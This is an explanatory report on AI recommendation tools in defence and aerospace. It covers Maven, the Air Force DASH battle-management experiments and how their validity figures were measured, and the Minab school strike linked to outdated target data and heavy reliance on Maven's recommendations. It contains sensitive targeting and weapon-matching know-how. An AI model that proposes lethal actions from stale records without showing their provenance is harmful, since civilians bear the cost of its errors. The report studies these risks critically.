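# AI recommendations in defence and aerospace: validity, explanation and use under time pressure

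## What are AI recommendations in defence and aerospace, and what is asked of them?

In defence and aerospace, an AI recommendation is a software output that proposes an action to a person, who decides whether to take it. The action may be a climb, a change of airport, a thruster burn or an air strike, and the person may have days to decide or only a few seconds. Engineers call such software a decision-support system, a term that also covers software that gives its user information or forecasts. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates these systems to the 1970s. The early ones ran on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand, and developers have since moved towards systems that learn patterns from data.

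### Informing, recommending and acting

Software can inform, recommend or act by itself. An image-recognition program informs when it finds a vehicle in drone video and draws a yellow box around it. A program that proposes firing at that vehicle with a particular launcher is making a recommendation. The American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis can act by themselves: since the 1980s they have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator switches that mode on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). This report covers only recommendations, though the boundaries between these categories are not always clear. A list of possible threats ranked by urgency is formally just information, but an officer who works down it from the top is following advice.

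Recommendations are also hard to separate from automated action. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say military decision support can include automating the steps that carry out a decision, such as writing the fire order and sending it to an artillery unit once a human has approved. Sometimes the same calculation can either advise a person or control the machine directly. Many pilots fly a collision-avoidance instruction by hand, but on some Airbus airliners the autopilot can fly it. European aviation regulators also classify AI by how much it leaves to the human.

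### From days to seconds

The decisions that take longest concern a course of action, a military plan that sets out which forces or weapons do what, where and in what order. The US process for planning a day of air strikes takes 72 hours. Planners match targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, escorts and tankers. They often have to repeat the matching because the best match for one target uses something that another needs. Software could propose such a plan, or large parts of it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found several newer Air Force tools for parts of the work, but none that appeared to manage the whole cycle.

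A satellite operator may also have days to decide. Tracking data show that a piece of debris will pass dangerously close, and the software proposes a small burn that would widen the gap. Decisions in the air must be made within minutes. When a passenger falls seriously ill over the ocean, a planning tool can rank the airports within reach by distance, weather and runway and suggest where to divert. An air traffic controller may see a warning that two aircraft will come too close in eight minutes, along with a suggested solution, such as having one of them descend.

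A weapon may also have to be matched to a target within minutes if the target is a launcher about to drive off. The software compares nearby aircraft and batteries and lists the most suitable first. The shortest time limit applies to the resolution advisory, a cockpit instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate, which a collision-avoidance system issues when a possible collision with another aircraft is seconds away.

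These cases differ in their time budget, which is the time between detecting a problem and the last moment when acting still helps.

### What kinds of software produce the advice

Rules are the oldest method. A rule might be to issue a certain instruction when another aircraft is within a certain distance and closing at a certain speed. The collision-avoidance system on most of the world's airliners works roughly this way, so machine advice has been routine in this part of aerospace for decades. An optimiser instead searches many possible assignments for the one that scores best on a measure its designers have chosen, such as the least fuel or the shortest delay. Parcel companies use optimisers to schedule deliveries, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think these programs are well suited to allocating military aircraft.

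A machine-learned classifier learns from labelled examples. One trained on many pictures of tanks and trucks, for instance, can label a new picture, usually with a score. The label by itself is only information, but another program often uses it to make a recommendation. Large language models, the newest of the four, learn from very large bodies of text and code. They can answer questions in ordinary English, summarise reports and draft a course of action.

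One system may contain all of these, so it is worth asking what produced a given piece of advice. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one sort of "military AI" often does not apply to another. The same is true of praise, since a good record in collision avoidance is poor evidence for a tool that proposes battle plans. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Aircraft follow physical laws closely enough for a computer to work out where two of them will be in half a minute. No amount of data can remove the uncertainty about what an enemy commander will do tomorrow, and data about war are scarce.

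Armed forces have adopted AI systems despite that problem. Ukraine uses Delta, and Israel uses Gospel and Lavender, all of which gather and sift intelligence, usually to support targeting. China is experimenting with its own systems, but the most widely documented case is American.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for combining data and supporting decisions. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first to search drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor.

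Maven shows on one map information that officers once had to collect from separate terminals. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video. When a user picks a target, the system proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Maven therefore provides information, recommends weapons and passes on orders, and a person decides between the recommendation and the order.

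The first trial, by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in 2020, did not go especially well. Two years later the system was central to how the corps chose its targets. In exercises, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000. Officials and analysts often repeat this impressive comparison, but it compares an exercise with a war, and it measures efficiency, not whether the 20 people made as few mistakes.

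Maven has spread quickly since then. A 2024 contract was meant to bring it to thousands of users at five commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). By May 2025 it had some 20,000 users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September. The war with Iran began between those dates, on 28 February. Since 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), all authorised personnel in a long list of Marine Corps commands can have accounts, and the ceiling of the Pentagon's contract with Palantir is nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Not all of these people choose targets. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, supply, readiness and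 budgeting among the newer uses.

The language model is a fairly late addition. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. According to CSIS, such a model appears to let users ask questions in plain language and to look for patterns across thousands of detections from the image-recognition programs. It can also help develop courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) goes further and describes commanders using the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists within minutes of a damage report. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, rejects the idea that AI picks the targets and calls targeting a process. The two accounts can be reconciled, since a person can approve every strike while choosing from a list that software wrote and sorted.

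Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Maven work had moved from Claude to other models months before September 2026, a Pentagon official told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's Shyam Sankar said in an interview that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and that people who build applications choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The Pentagon official also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But users can like a fast model that gives bad advice, and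 a test of Maven with one language model does not show how it will perform with the next.

### Valid, explainable, actionable

A recommendation is valid if its facts are true, its action is feasible and permitted, and it serves the user's aim at the moment of action. A valid recommendation can therefore become invalid if the situation changes before the user acts. Explainability is how far a system can show its user why it gave an output, in a form the user can use. It matters whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output rather than only sounding convincing. Actionability is whether the user can understand, check and carry out a recommendation before it loses its value.

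These properties come apart, as an invented case shows. A passenger on an airliner has a heart attack, and the diversion tool recommends an airport called Northfield. Suppose first that the tool explains itself well: Northfield is the nearest airport with a long runway, good weather and a cardiac unit in town. The explanation is faithful, and the crew have ten minutes before they must turn, enough to radio the ground and ask. But the cardiac unit closed last spring and the database still lists it. The advice is explainable and actionable, and it is not valid. (The crew may still be saved by the ten minutes, if they use them.)

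Now suppose the cardiac unit is open and Northfield is the right choice, but the screen shows only the airport's name and the number 0.94. The crew can confirm the weather, the runway and the hospital by radio in time, and they can land there. The recommendation is valid and actionable, but the crew don't know why the tool recommended Northfield over the airport they had in mind.

In the last version, the advice is right and the reasons are short, clear and faithful, but the tool produces them only 40 seconds before the aircraft must turn. The call to the ground takes three minutes, so the crew has to obey or ignore the advice without being able to check it.

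### The price of checking

A crew in that position can rely on a machine's advice, or on its silence, more than the machine's accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias. It can also reject the advice more than the machine's accuracy warrants, which is called algorithm aversion.

The obvious remedy for both is to let people see and check the reasons for a recommendation, but this takes time. Meanwhile, the launcher may drive off, the aircraft may fly past its turning point, or the facts behind the recommendation may go out of date. By the time a user has checked everything, a well-founded recommendation may no longer be worth following, but a user who checks nothing has effectively handed the decision to the system. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval of targets could become "a mere formality".

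Good software could plausibly ease this problem. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If a machine gathers the data, people should have more time to think, and CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigour. But a headquarters can also use the saved time to work on more targets. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven, and Klare reports that many analysts worry the time for human review keeps shrinking.

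Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours, an average of a little over 14 seconds per strike. He sells the system, and his figure may leave out officers who review the targets separately.

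## What makes a recommendation valid, and how is that measured?

Sankar's figure measures how fast plans are produced, and its usefulness depends on how many of the thousand plans are valid. For a plan to be valid, its facts must be true, the inference from those facts to the action must be sound, and the action must be feasible, permitted and consistent with the user's aim. No single judge can assess all five conditions.

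### The parts of validity

In an invented example, software recommends that two fighters attack a missile launcher with a heat-seeking weapon at 14:20. Its inputs are true if the object is a launcher, if it is where the map shows it, and if the fighters carry the weapon listed in the database. Confirming this requires a check against the real world, such as a second sensor reading or a call to the squadron. Software can help by comparing its sources and flagging disagreements, but it will find no disagreement between two databases that contain the same copied mistake. The facts must also still be true at 14:20.

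The inference is easier to check in some kinds of software than in others. An engineer can redo an optimiser's fuel calculations with a second program, or trace which rule a rule-based system applied. A learned classifier or a language model has no such steps to check, so testers run it on many cases with known answers and count the errors.

A recommendation is feasible if the fighters have the range and fuel to reach the launcher before it leaves, and their weapon can find and destroy it. Most of this is physics and arithmetic, so a simulator can check it, but only against the limits that someone built into the simulator. If it doesn't model cloud, a plan that ignores cloud will pass.

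Whether an action is permitted depends partly on facts that software can check, such as whether a target lies outside a restricted zone or an aircraft has clearance to cross a border. It can also depend on whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, which the law of war leaves to a commander's judgement.

Checking whether a recommendation fits the user's aim is the hardest part to automate. Officers write down a "commander's intent", a short statement of what an operation should achieve, and software can rank options against it. Only the commander can say whether the top option is what they meant. For example, destroying a launcher may be possible and lawful but still a mistake if the commander wanted to follow it back to its depot.

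The US Air Force uses a similar breakdown. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes software that had to work out which actions were "possible, permissible, and desirable", which are roughly the last three parts. The truth of the inputs is often in doubt in a war, but hardly in an exercise, where the organisers invent the facts.

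A list of valid options can still leave out the best one. Air Force testers treat this as a question of completeness. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led an early experiment, said in JBSA News' *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* (2024) that he did not want the machine to omit good options that were "physically possible and tactically sound". People also leave options out. One sergeant said that when he needs sensors on something, he automatically thinks of a particular reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.

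### How the Air Force runs its tests

Those remarks come from a series of experiments in Las Vegas, most of them under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The experiments are based on a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Thirteen of the 52 belong to battle management, which means directing forces during a fight, and each informs the next. They include whether an object calls for action, which weapon to match to it, and what course of action to build around that weapon.

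Each of the 2025 rounds tested one decision. Crews of air battle managers first worked through a simulated fight with the tools they use at their home bases. Software developers watched them, wrote a program to help with that decision, and tried it with the crews over two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. The crews then faced similar fights with the new software.

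Henley reports that in the first round, in April 2025, average decision time fell sevenfold and the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate similar to people's. The crews used the software second, after practising on a similar problem, so practice may explain part of the gain, though probably not a sevenfold one.

### DASH-2: matching weapons to targets

For the second round, in July 2025, six companies and one military team built software to help choose the best available weapon against a given target. The crews could use Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber units as well as aircraft. When an order came in, the software listed the weapons that could carry it out, best first, and a battle manager chose from the list.

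The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives the official results. The machines took less than ten seconds to make a recommendation and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Their accuracy was "on par with human performance". In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

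The Air Force has not published the human error rate for this round, so "on par" could mean that the machine and the crew both did well or both did poorly. If the machine has the same error rate as the crew but offers 30 times as many options, it also offers 30 times as many bad ones.

The 70% figure is more informative than it looks. If one change would have removed two thirds of the errors, those errors had a common cause. Such a tool does not fail at random, three times in every ten. It may work perfectly for an hour and then get a whole group of similar problems wrong, and a user who has checked a few good answers will not see that coming. (The figure above 90% is a projection, and the Air Force has not reported a run with the corrected program.)

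Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave a less favourable account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". One plan, for example, sent a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target that the sensor could not detect through cloud. He blamed the short schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

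Such errors seem to have come from missing data, although The War Zone's headline attributed them to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the tests, told DefenseScoop that some experiments produced inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. A battle manager considers the weather without being told to. The program reasoned correctly from the data it had, but the plan failed on feasibility because that data did not include the weather.

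Even the reported speed gains differ. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put it at sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. An airman quoted in the same article recalled that the unaided process took about ten minutes. One figure may be for the software alone and another for a crew using it, but the Air Force has not explained the difference.

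Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, also told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message. A validity percentage leaves out these failures because it covers only the recommendations a tool makes, so a program that misses half the messages still scores 100% if it handles the rest perfectly.

### DASH-3: building a course of action

The third round, in September 2025, set a harder task. Given a target and a weapon, the software had to add everything else the attack would need, such as refuelling, jamming, reconnaissance and routes, and put it in order. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

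Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best program's courses of action showed "97% viability and tactical validity". Of the options people produced, 48% were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the programs took less than a minute.

Ohlund gave most of the caveats himself in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The 97% is the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published scores for the others. Selecting the best tool after the event slightly overstates how good it is, because any top score is partly luck. A buyer would also want to know how far the worst tool fell below the best.

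The human score is low partly because the organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most had trained for air operations but had to combine space, naval, cyber and electronic-warfare forces. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, though Ohlund described the group as a mix of younger and more senior people in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. A crew planning the kind of strike it practises every month would presumably do better than 48%, but nobody has published a figure for that.

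The operators also worked without their usual data. Real performance figures for missiles and jammers are classified, and it can take months to get new software approved for classified networks, so the organisers used unclassified approximations. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents and spreadsheets beforehand. Ohlund said the computer does not forget, but many of the people forgot or misremembered parts of the material under pressure.

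But the winning program's developers had cleaned the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use, so its 97% result partly reflects their work. In a war, the data would arrive untidy and keep changing, and someone would have to repeat that preparation or the program would have to work without it.

Weather is a more serious gap. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include it, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand during the exercise. Weather had spoiled some of the plans in the earlier experiments. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem of the infrared weapon under cloud.

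Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. The result is still impressive. It shows that software with well-prepared data can keep track of more constraints at once than tired people working outside their speciality. It doesn't show that AI outperforms human planners in general, but a headquarters in a large war might well have many people working in those conditions.

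### Who decided what was valid?

All these percentages depend on someone having marked the plans. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024), the notice for a forerunner of DASH in September 2024, lists speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as the criteria for judging software. It also includes the question of whether testers could measure the usefulness, cost and risk of each plan. The calls for DASH-2 and DASH-3, both reposted on the tender site BidNet Direct, list the same four criteria. None of the three notices includes a marking scheme or a definition of a correct plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2024) lists a February 2024 report on an experiment with weapon matching, but as a controlled document.

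Judging by the wording, "viable" probably means that forces could carry the plan out, and "tactically valid" that an experienced officer would call it sound. If so, the score covers whether the plan is feasible and, in part, whether it fits the commander's aim, but not whether the inputs are true.

The scores could change considerably depending on who marked the plans, whether they knew which plans came from a machine, and how strict they were. If officers marked the plans, the score measures agreement with those officers. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH-3 participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", good foundations that still needed work. General Claude likewise spoke of plans that needed only a little more to become viable. A strict marker would fail plans like these that a lenient one would pass.

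The last is the number of plans. If the winner produced 34 plans and 33 passed, it scored 97%, but a standard confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 85% to 99%. Testing thousands of plans would narrow that range less than it might seem, because answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. The number of different problems matters more, and DASH-2 had about 20.

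The figures the Air Force has released also don't match what it set out to measure. In its calls for DASH-2 and DASH-3, it asked how accurate the human-machine team's decisions are. The DASH-3 figures compare a machine's options with people's, and the Air Force has not published how often the two together settled on a valid plan. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, expects such teams to outperform either partner alone. "They're not perfect," she said of the tools in the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, but operators wanted them tomorrow, she said. The operators' enthusiasm is good evidence that the tools are pleasant to use and save time.

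The 2026 rounds have not filled the gap. In May the Air Force linked three companies' programs, one to find possible actions, one to match weapons to them and one to build the courses of action. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that operators acted as expert evaluators and that plan quality rose in the second week, but it gives no score. One captain said his team completed five or six taskings in the time one had taken the week before. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that data analysis was still under way.

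Linking the steps makes validity harder to achieve, since an error in one passes to the next. If each of the 13 battle-management decisions had a 97% chance of being right and errors were independent, all 13 would be right only about 67% of the time (0.97¹³). Real errors are not independent, and a person or a later program may catch some of them, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly small error rates add up.

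The latest round also tested whether recommendations stayed within the rules of engagement, which the organisers changed while the crews were working. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that showed crews and developers how each run was going, but again gives no validity figures. Ohlund wants future experiments to pose problems with no perfect answer. These would be more like war but harder to score, because two officers could choose differently and both be right.

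### What an error rate means in use

In DASH-2, two programs each produced 6,000 solutions. At the published validity rates of 70% and 97%, that many solutions would include 1,800 and 180 invalid ones respectively, or 90 and nine per problem if spread over 20 problems. These figures are only an illustration, because they combine results from different tools and tasks, and the Air Force has not said that any one program produced 6,000 plans at either rate.

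Checking all 6,000 options from one hour's output would take 50 hours at 30 seconds each, so a battle manager looks only at the top of the list. The validity of the first few options therefore matters far more than the average over all of them, but the Air Force has published only overall rates. A program could be perfectly usable despite many bad options if it ranked them last, or dangerous with only a few if it ranked them first.

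The DASH crews received their targets from the scenario. In a war, other software may have picked out the target, and a low error rate can then be very misleading. Suppose a detector searches satellite pictures containing 10,000 objects, of which 1% are military. Its sensitivity is 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the military objects, and its specificity is 97%, meaning it passes over 97% of the civilian ones.

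| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilian | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 392 | 9,608 | 10,000 |

The detector nominates 392 objects, of which 95 are military. Only 24% of its nominations are correct, although it classifies 97% of all the objects correctly. Civilian objects outnumber military ones 99 to 1, so the 3% of civilian objects it nominates by mistake outnumber the 95% of military objects it nominates correctly.

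In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are military, the share of nominations that are right is

sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 0.01 this gives 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0297), or 0.24. With *p* at 0.5, 97% of the same detector's nominations would be correct. Developers often test on collections with plenty of examples of each kind, and a detector that did well on such a collection could be wrong in three out of four nominations over a city. A test score therefore means little without knowing the mix of objects both in the test and where the detector will be used.

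To make 90% of the nominations in this example right, the detector's specificity would have to rise from 97% to about 99.9%. Checking the nominated objects a second time is often more practical. If another sensor with the same error rates examined all 392, it would confirm about 90 of the military objects and nine of the civilian ones, so roughly 91% of those it confirmed would be military. This works only if the second sensor makes different mistakes from the first. Running the same picture through the same program again adds no information, and an analyst who sees only that picture, with a box already drawn round the object, may not add much either.

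These errors carry over into every later step. A weapon-matching program can choose a suitable aircraft, with enough fuel and the right weapon for the weather, and still send it to attack a bus that was mistaken for a target.

### Language models as aids

Language models pose a further difficulty for testers because their false statements read as fluently as their true ones. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, but warned that language models may lack training in military jargon and acronyms. The Air Force has not named the companies or said which of their tools used a language model. The participants had also grounded the tools in a fixed set of briefing documents, a well-known way to reduce hallucinations. The finding may therefore not hold for a general-purpose chatbot working from live reports.

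In a small test in the Brazilian Air Force, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline assistant for analysts who identify radars and antennas in reconnaissance pictures. When an analyst asks a question, the program searches the official manual for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer that cites the source. The analyst can then look up the passage, so one kind of input, the content of the manual, is easy to check. This does not help the analyst tell whether the object in the picture is really a radar.

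The test had ten multiple-choice questions on the basics of radio waves and antennas. Four experienced analysts answered them with the manual open and scored 10, 10, 10 and 8. The assistant scored 8 and took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. Its score equalled the lowest analyst's and was below their average of 9.5, though Dantas and colleagues write that the system matched the human score. Ten questions are also too few for a precise estimate, since a system that gets eight right could have a true success rate of anything from about 49% to 94%.

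The assistant took 7.1 minutes when it replied with only a single letter and no reasons. When it also had to justify each answer in a few lines, which the researchers call essential for auditing, it took 20.3 minutes and still scored 8. A smaller model dropped from 7 correct answers to 5 when it had to give reasons. The researchers suspect that an early mistake in the written justification led the model towards a wrong choice. However, they also used a more random setting for the longer answers, and a difference of two questions could be chance.

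All of the models were small enough to run on a laptop and are far weaker than the ones the Pentagon now uses, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The test is more useful for showing how much of validity a quiz leaves out. It measured whether a model could find facts in a manual, but the model never had to propose an action, so the test did not assess feasibility, permission or fit with the commander's aim.

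The analysts rated the workload of writing a target report by hand, without the assistant. They put the mental demand at 6 out of 7 and the effort at 5. These ratings support giving them some help and provide a baseline for judging whether the assistant makes the job easier. Dantas and colleagues have designed a follow-up in which the same analysts will write the report with the assistant, then rate the workload again and how far they trust the assistant.

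## How does a recommendation go out of date, and what happened at Minab?

The Air Force's experiments used invented facts that stayed true throughout the exercise. In a war, units move and buildings change hands, but the database entries about them stay the same until someone updates them. Software that relies on an old entry can rank targets sensibly, pick a suitable weapon for each and still recommend attacking something that is no longer there.

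### How advice ages

A recommendation is only as current as the oldest fact it depends on. To propose a strike on a building, a program may combine an aircraft's fuel state from a minute ago, this morning's weather forecast and a ten-year-old entry on what the building is. If that entry is wrong, the proposal is wrong, even though most of the data is recent and the map on the screen looks current. A user therefore needs to know a recommendation's provenance, which is the record of its sources and their dates.

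Even the date on a record can mislead. If a clerk copied the record into a new system last month, it may carry last month's date although nobody has looked at the site since 2013. To judge whether a record is current, users need to know when someone last observed the site and checked whether its label was still correct.

A launcher's position may be out of date within minutes. Facts about buildings change much more slowly, so people may be tempted not to recheck them. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of the sites on a list of 1,000 targets change their use each year. If nobody updates the list, about 10 entries would be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten (1,000 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰)). At any rate of change, a list that nobody updates becomes less accurate, even if no one makes a new mistake.

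Armed forces had this problem long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times (2026), the CIA had relied on outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director, George Tenet, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

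### The school and its record

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The building was once part of that base. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound, and by 2016 a fence separated the school from the rest.

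The New York Times found other changes in the pictures. The watchtowers near the building had gone, three public entrances had opened, someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink. It is not clear exactly when the school moved in.

The American record of the site fell out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the official database of potential targets, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Minab was also a low priority. The DIA had concentrated more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy.

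An analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but that tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

The Decoder also reports that the pictures used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, some three years after the fence went up. Even these pictures could have raised doubts if someone had compared them with pictures from 2013.

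### The warnings and the first day

A fixed site like the naval base would normally be a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure. US Central Command (CENTCOM) keeps a target list that has grown over decades, military lawyers scrutinise it, and reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional, separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

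Three sources told CNN that the platform staff use to develop targets displayed repeated alerts about old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts warned senior officers that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams quotes them. Two of the sources said that commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", because they were hurrying to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. CENTCOM did not respond when The New Arab asked about the report.

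The war began on Saturday 28 February 2026, a working day in Iran. Iranian authorities reported the first strikes around Minab at about 10:45 a.m. At least six hit the naval compound and another hit the school, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that parents were hurrying to the school at the time to take their children home.

The weapon was almost certainly an American Tomahawk cruise missile. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites missile fragments that match the type and a video of a Tomahawk striking the base next door on the same day. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. Amnesty International concluded from its own evidence that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound. The missile therefore seems to have gone where it was sent, and the mistake was in the choice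 of target.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Amnesty counted 156, including more than 120 children. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that Minab's prosecutor also put the total at 156. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157, including 123 children. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives an early figure of at least 165, and Iranian officials gave at least 175 in March.

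Reports differ on whether 168 is the total number of dead or only the number of children. The Associated Press, in Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), cites Iranian state media for a total of 168 dead. CNN cites the same media for 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in all. Someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. The lower counts look more reliable, since Amnesty and the UN mission both put the number of children killed at a little over 120.

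### The inquiry

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, within a week, the first two stages of the US military's damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school. On 11 March The New York Times reported an internal investigation's preliminary finding that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, which labelled the school building as a military target.

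Lawfare reports that a general from outside the chain of command took over the formal inquiry, which an official told NPR would determine "how this mistake happened". The general submitted a report to CENTCOM in April. As of early July, CENTCOM still held it, and nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts would normally review all the relevant intelligence. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control", but a US official told him that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

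CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, went a little further in public testimony in May, saying that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at the school. Members of Congress asked again for the inquiry's findings in a letter of 8 October, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), and set a deadline of 26 October. Bloomberg then reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. On 23 October they were still unpublished and had no release date, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

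### Was AI to blame?

At first, officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had looked at AI models and other data programs, and that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. They thought it was an ordinary human mistake of the kind that happens in wars.

Albergotti made the case more strongly a week later, drawing on former officers and people familiar with the campaign. He argued that people had put the compound on a target list long before the war, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. He also thought AI might have prevented the strike. Image-comparison software could have detected the new walls, and even an internet search could have found the school, which Reuters located in Iranian business listings.

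That last argument is plausible, but it depends on someone running the search. The military already had software for comparing satellite pictures, and reviewers were supposed to request it when something looked odd. An outdated record would have given them little reason to request it.

Bloomberg's account in September, which cited people involved in the internal review, gave AI a larger role. According to EconoTimes's summary, they said that Maven recommended the school for attack on the first day because military records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guard facility. They also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the software had cut the work of drawing up target lists from hours to minutes. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also lists compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the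 failures, along with the outdated intelligence.

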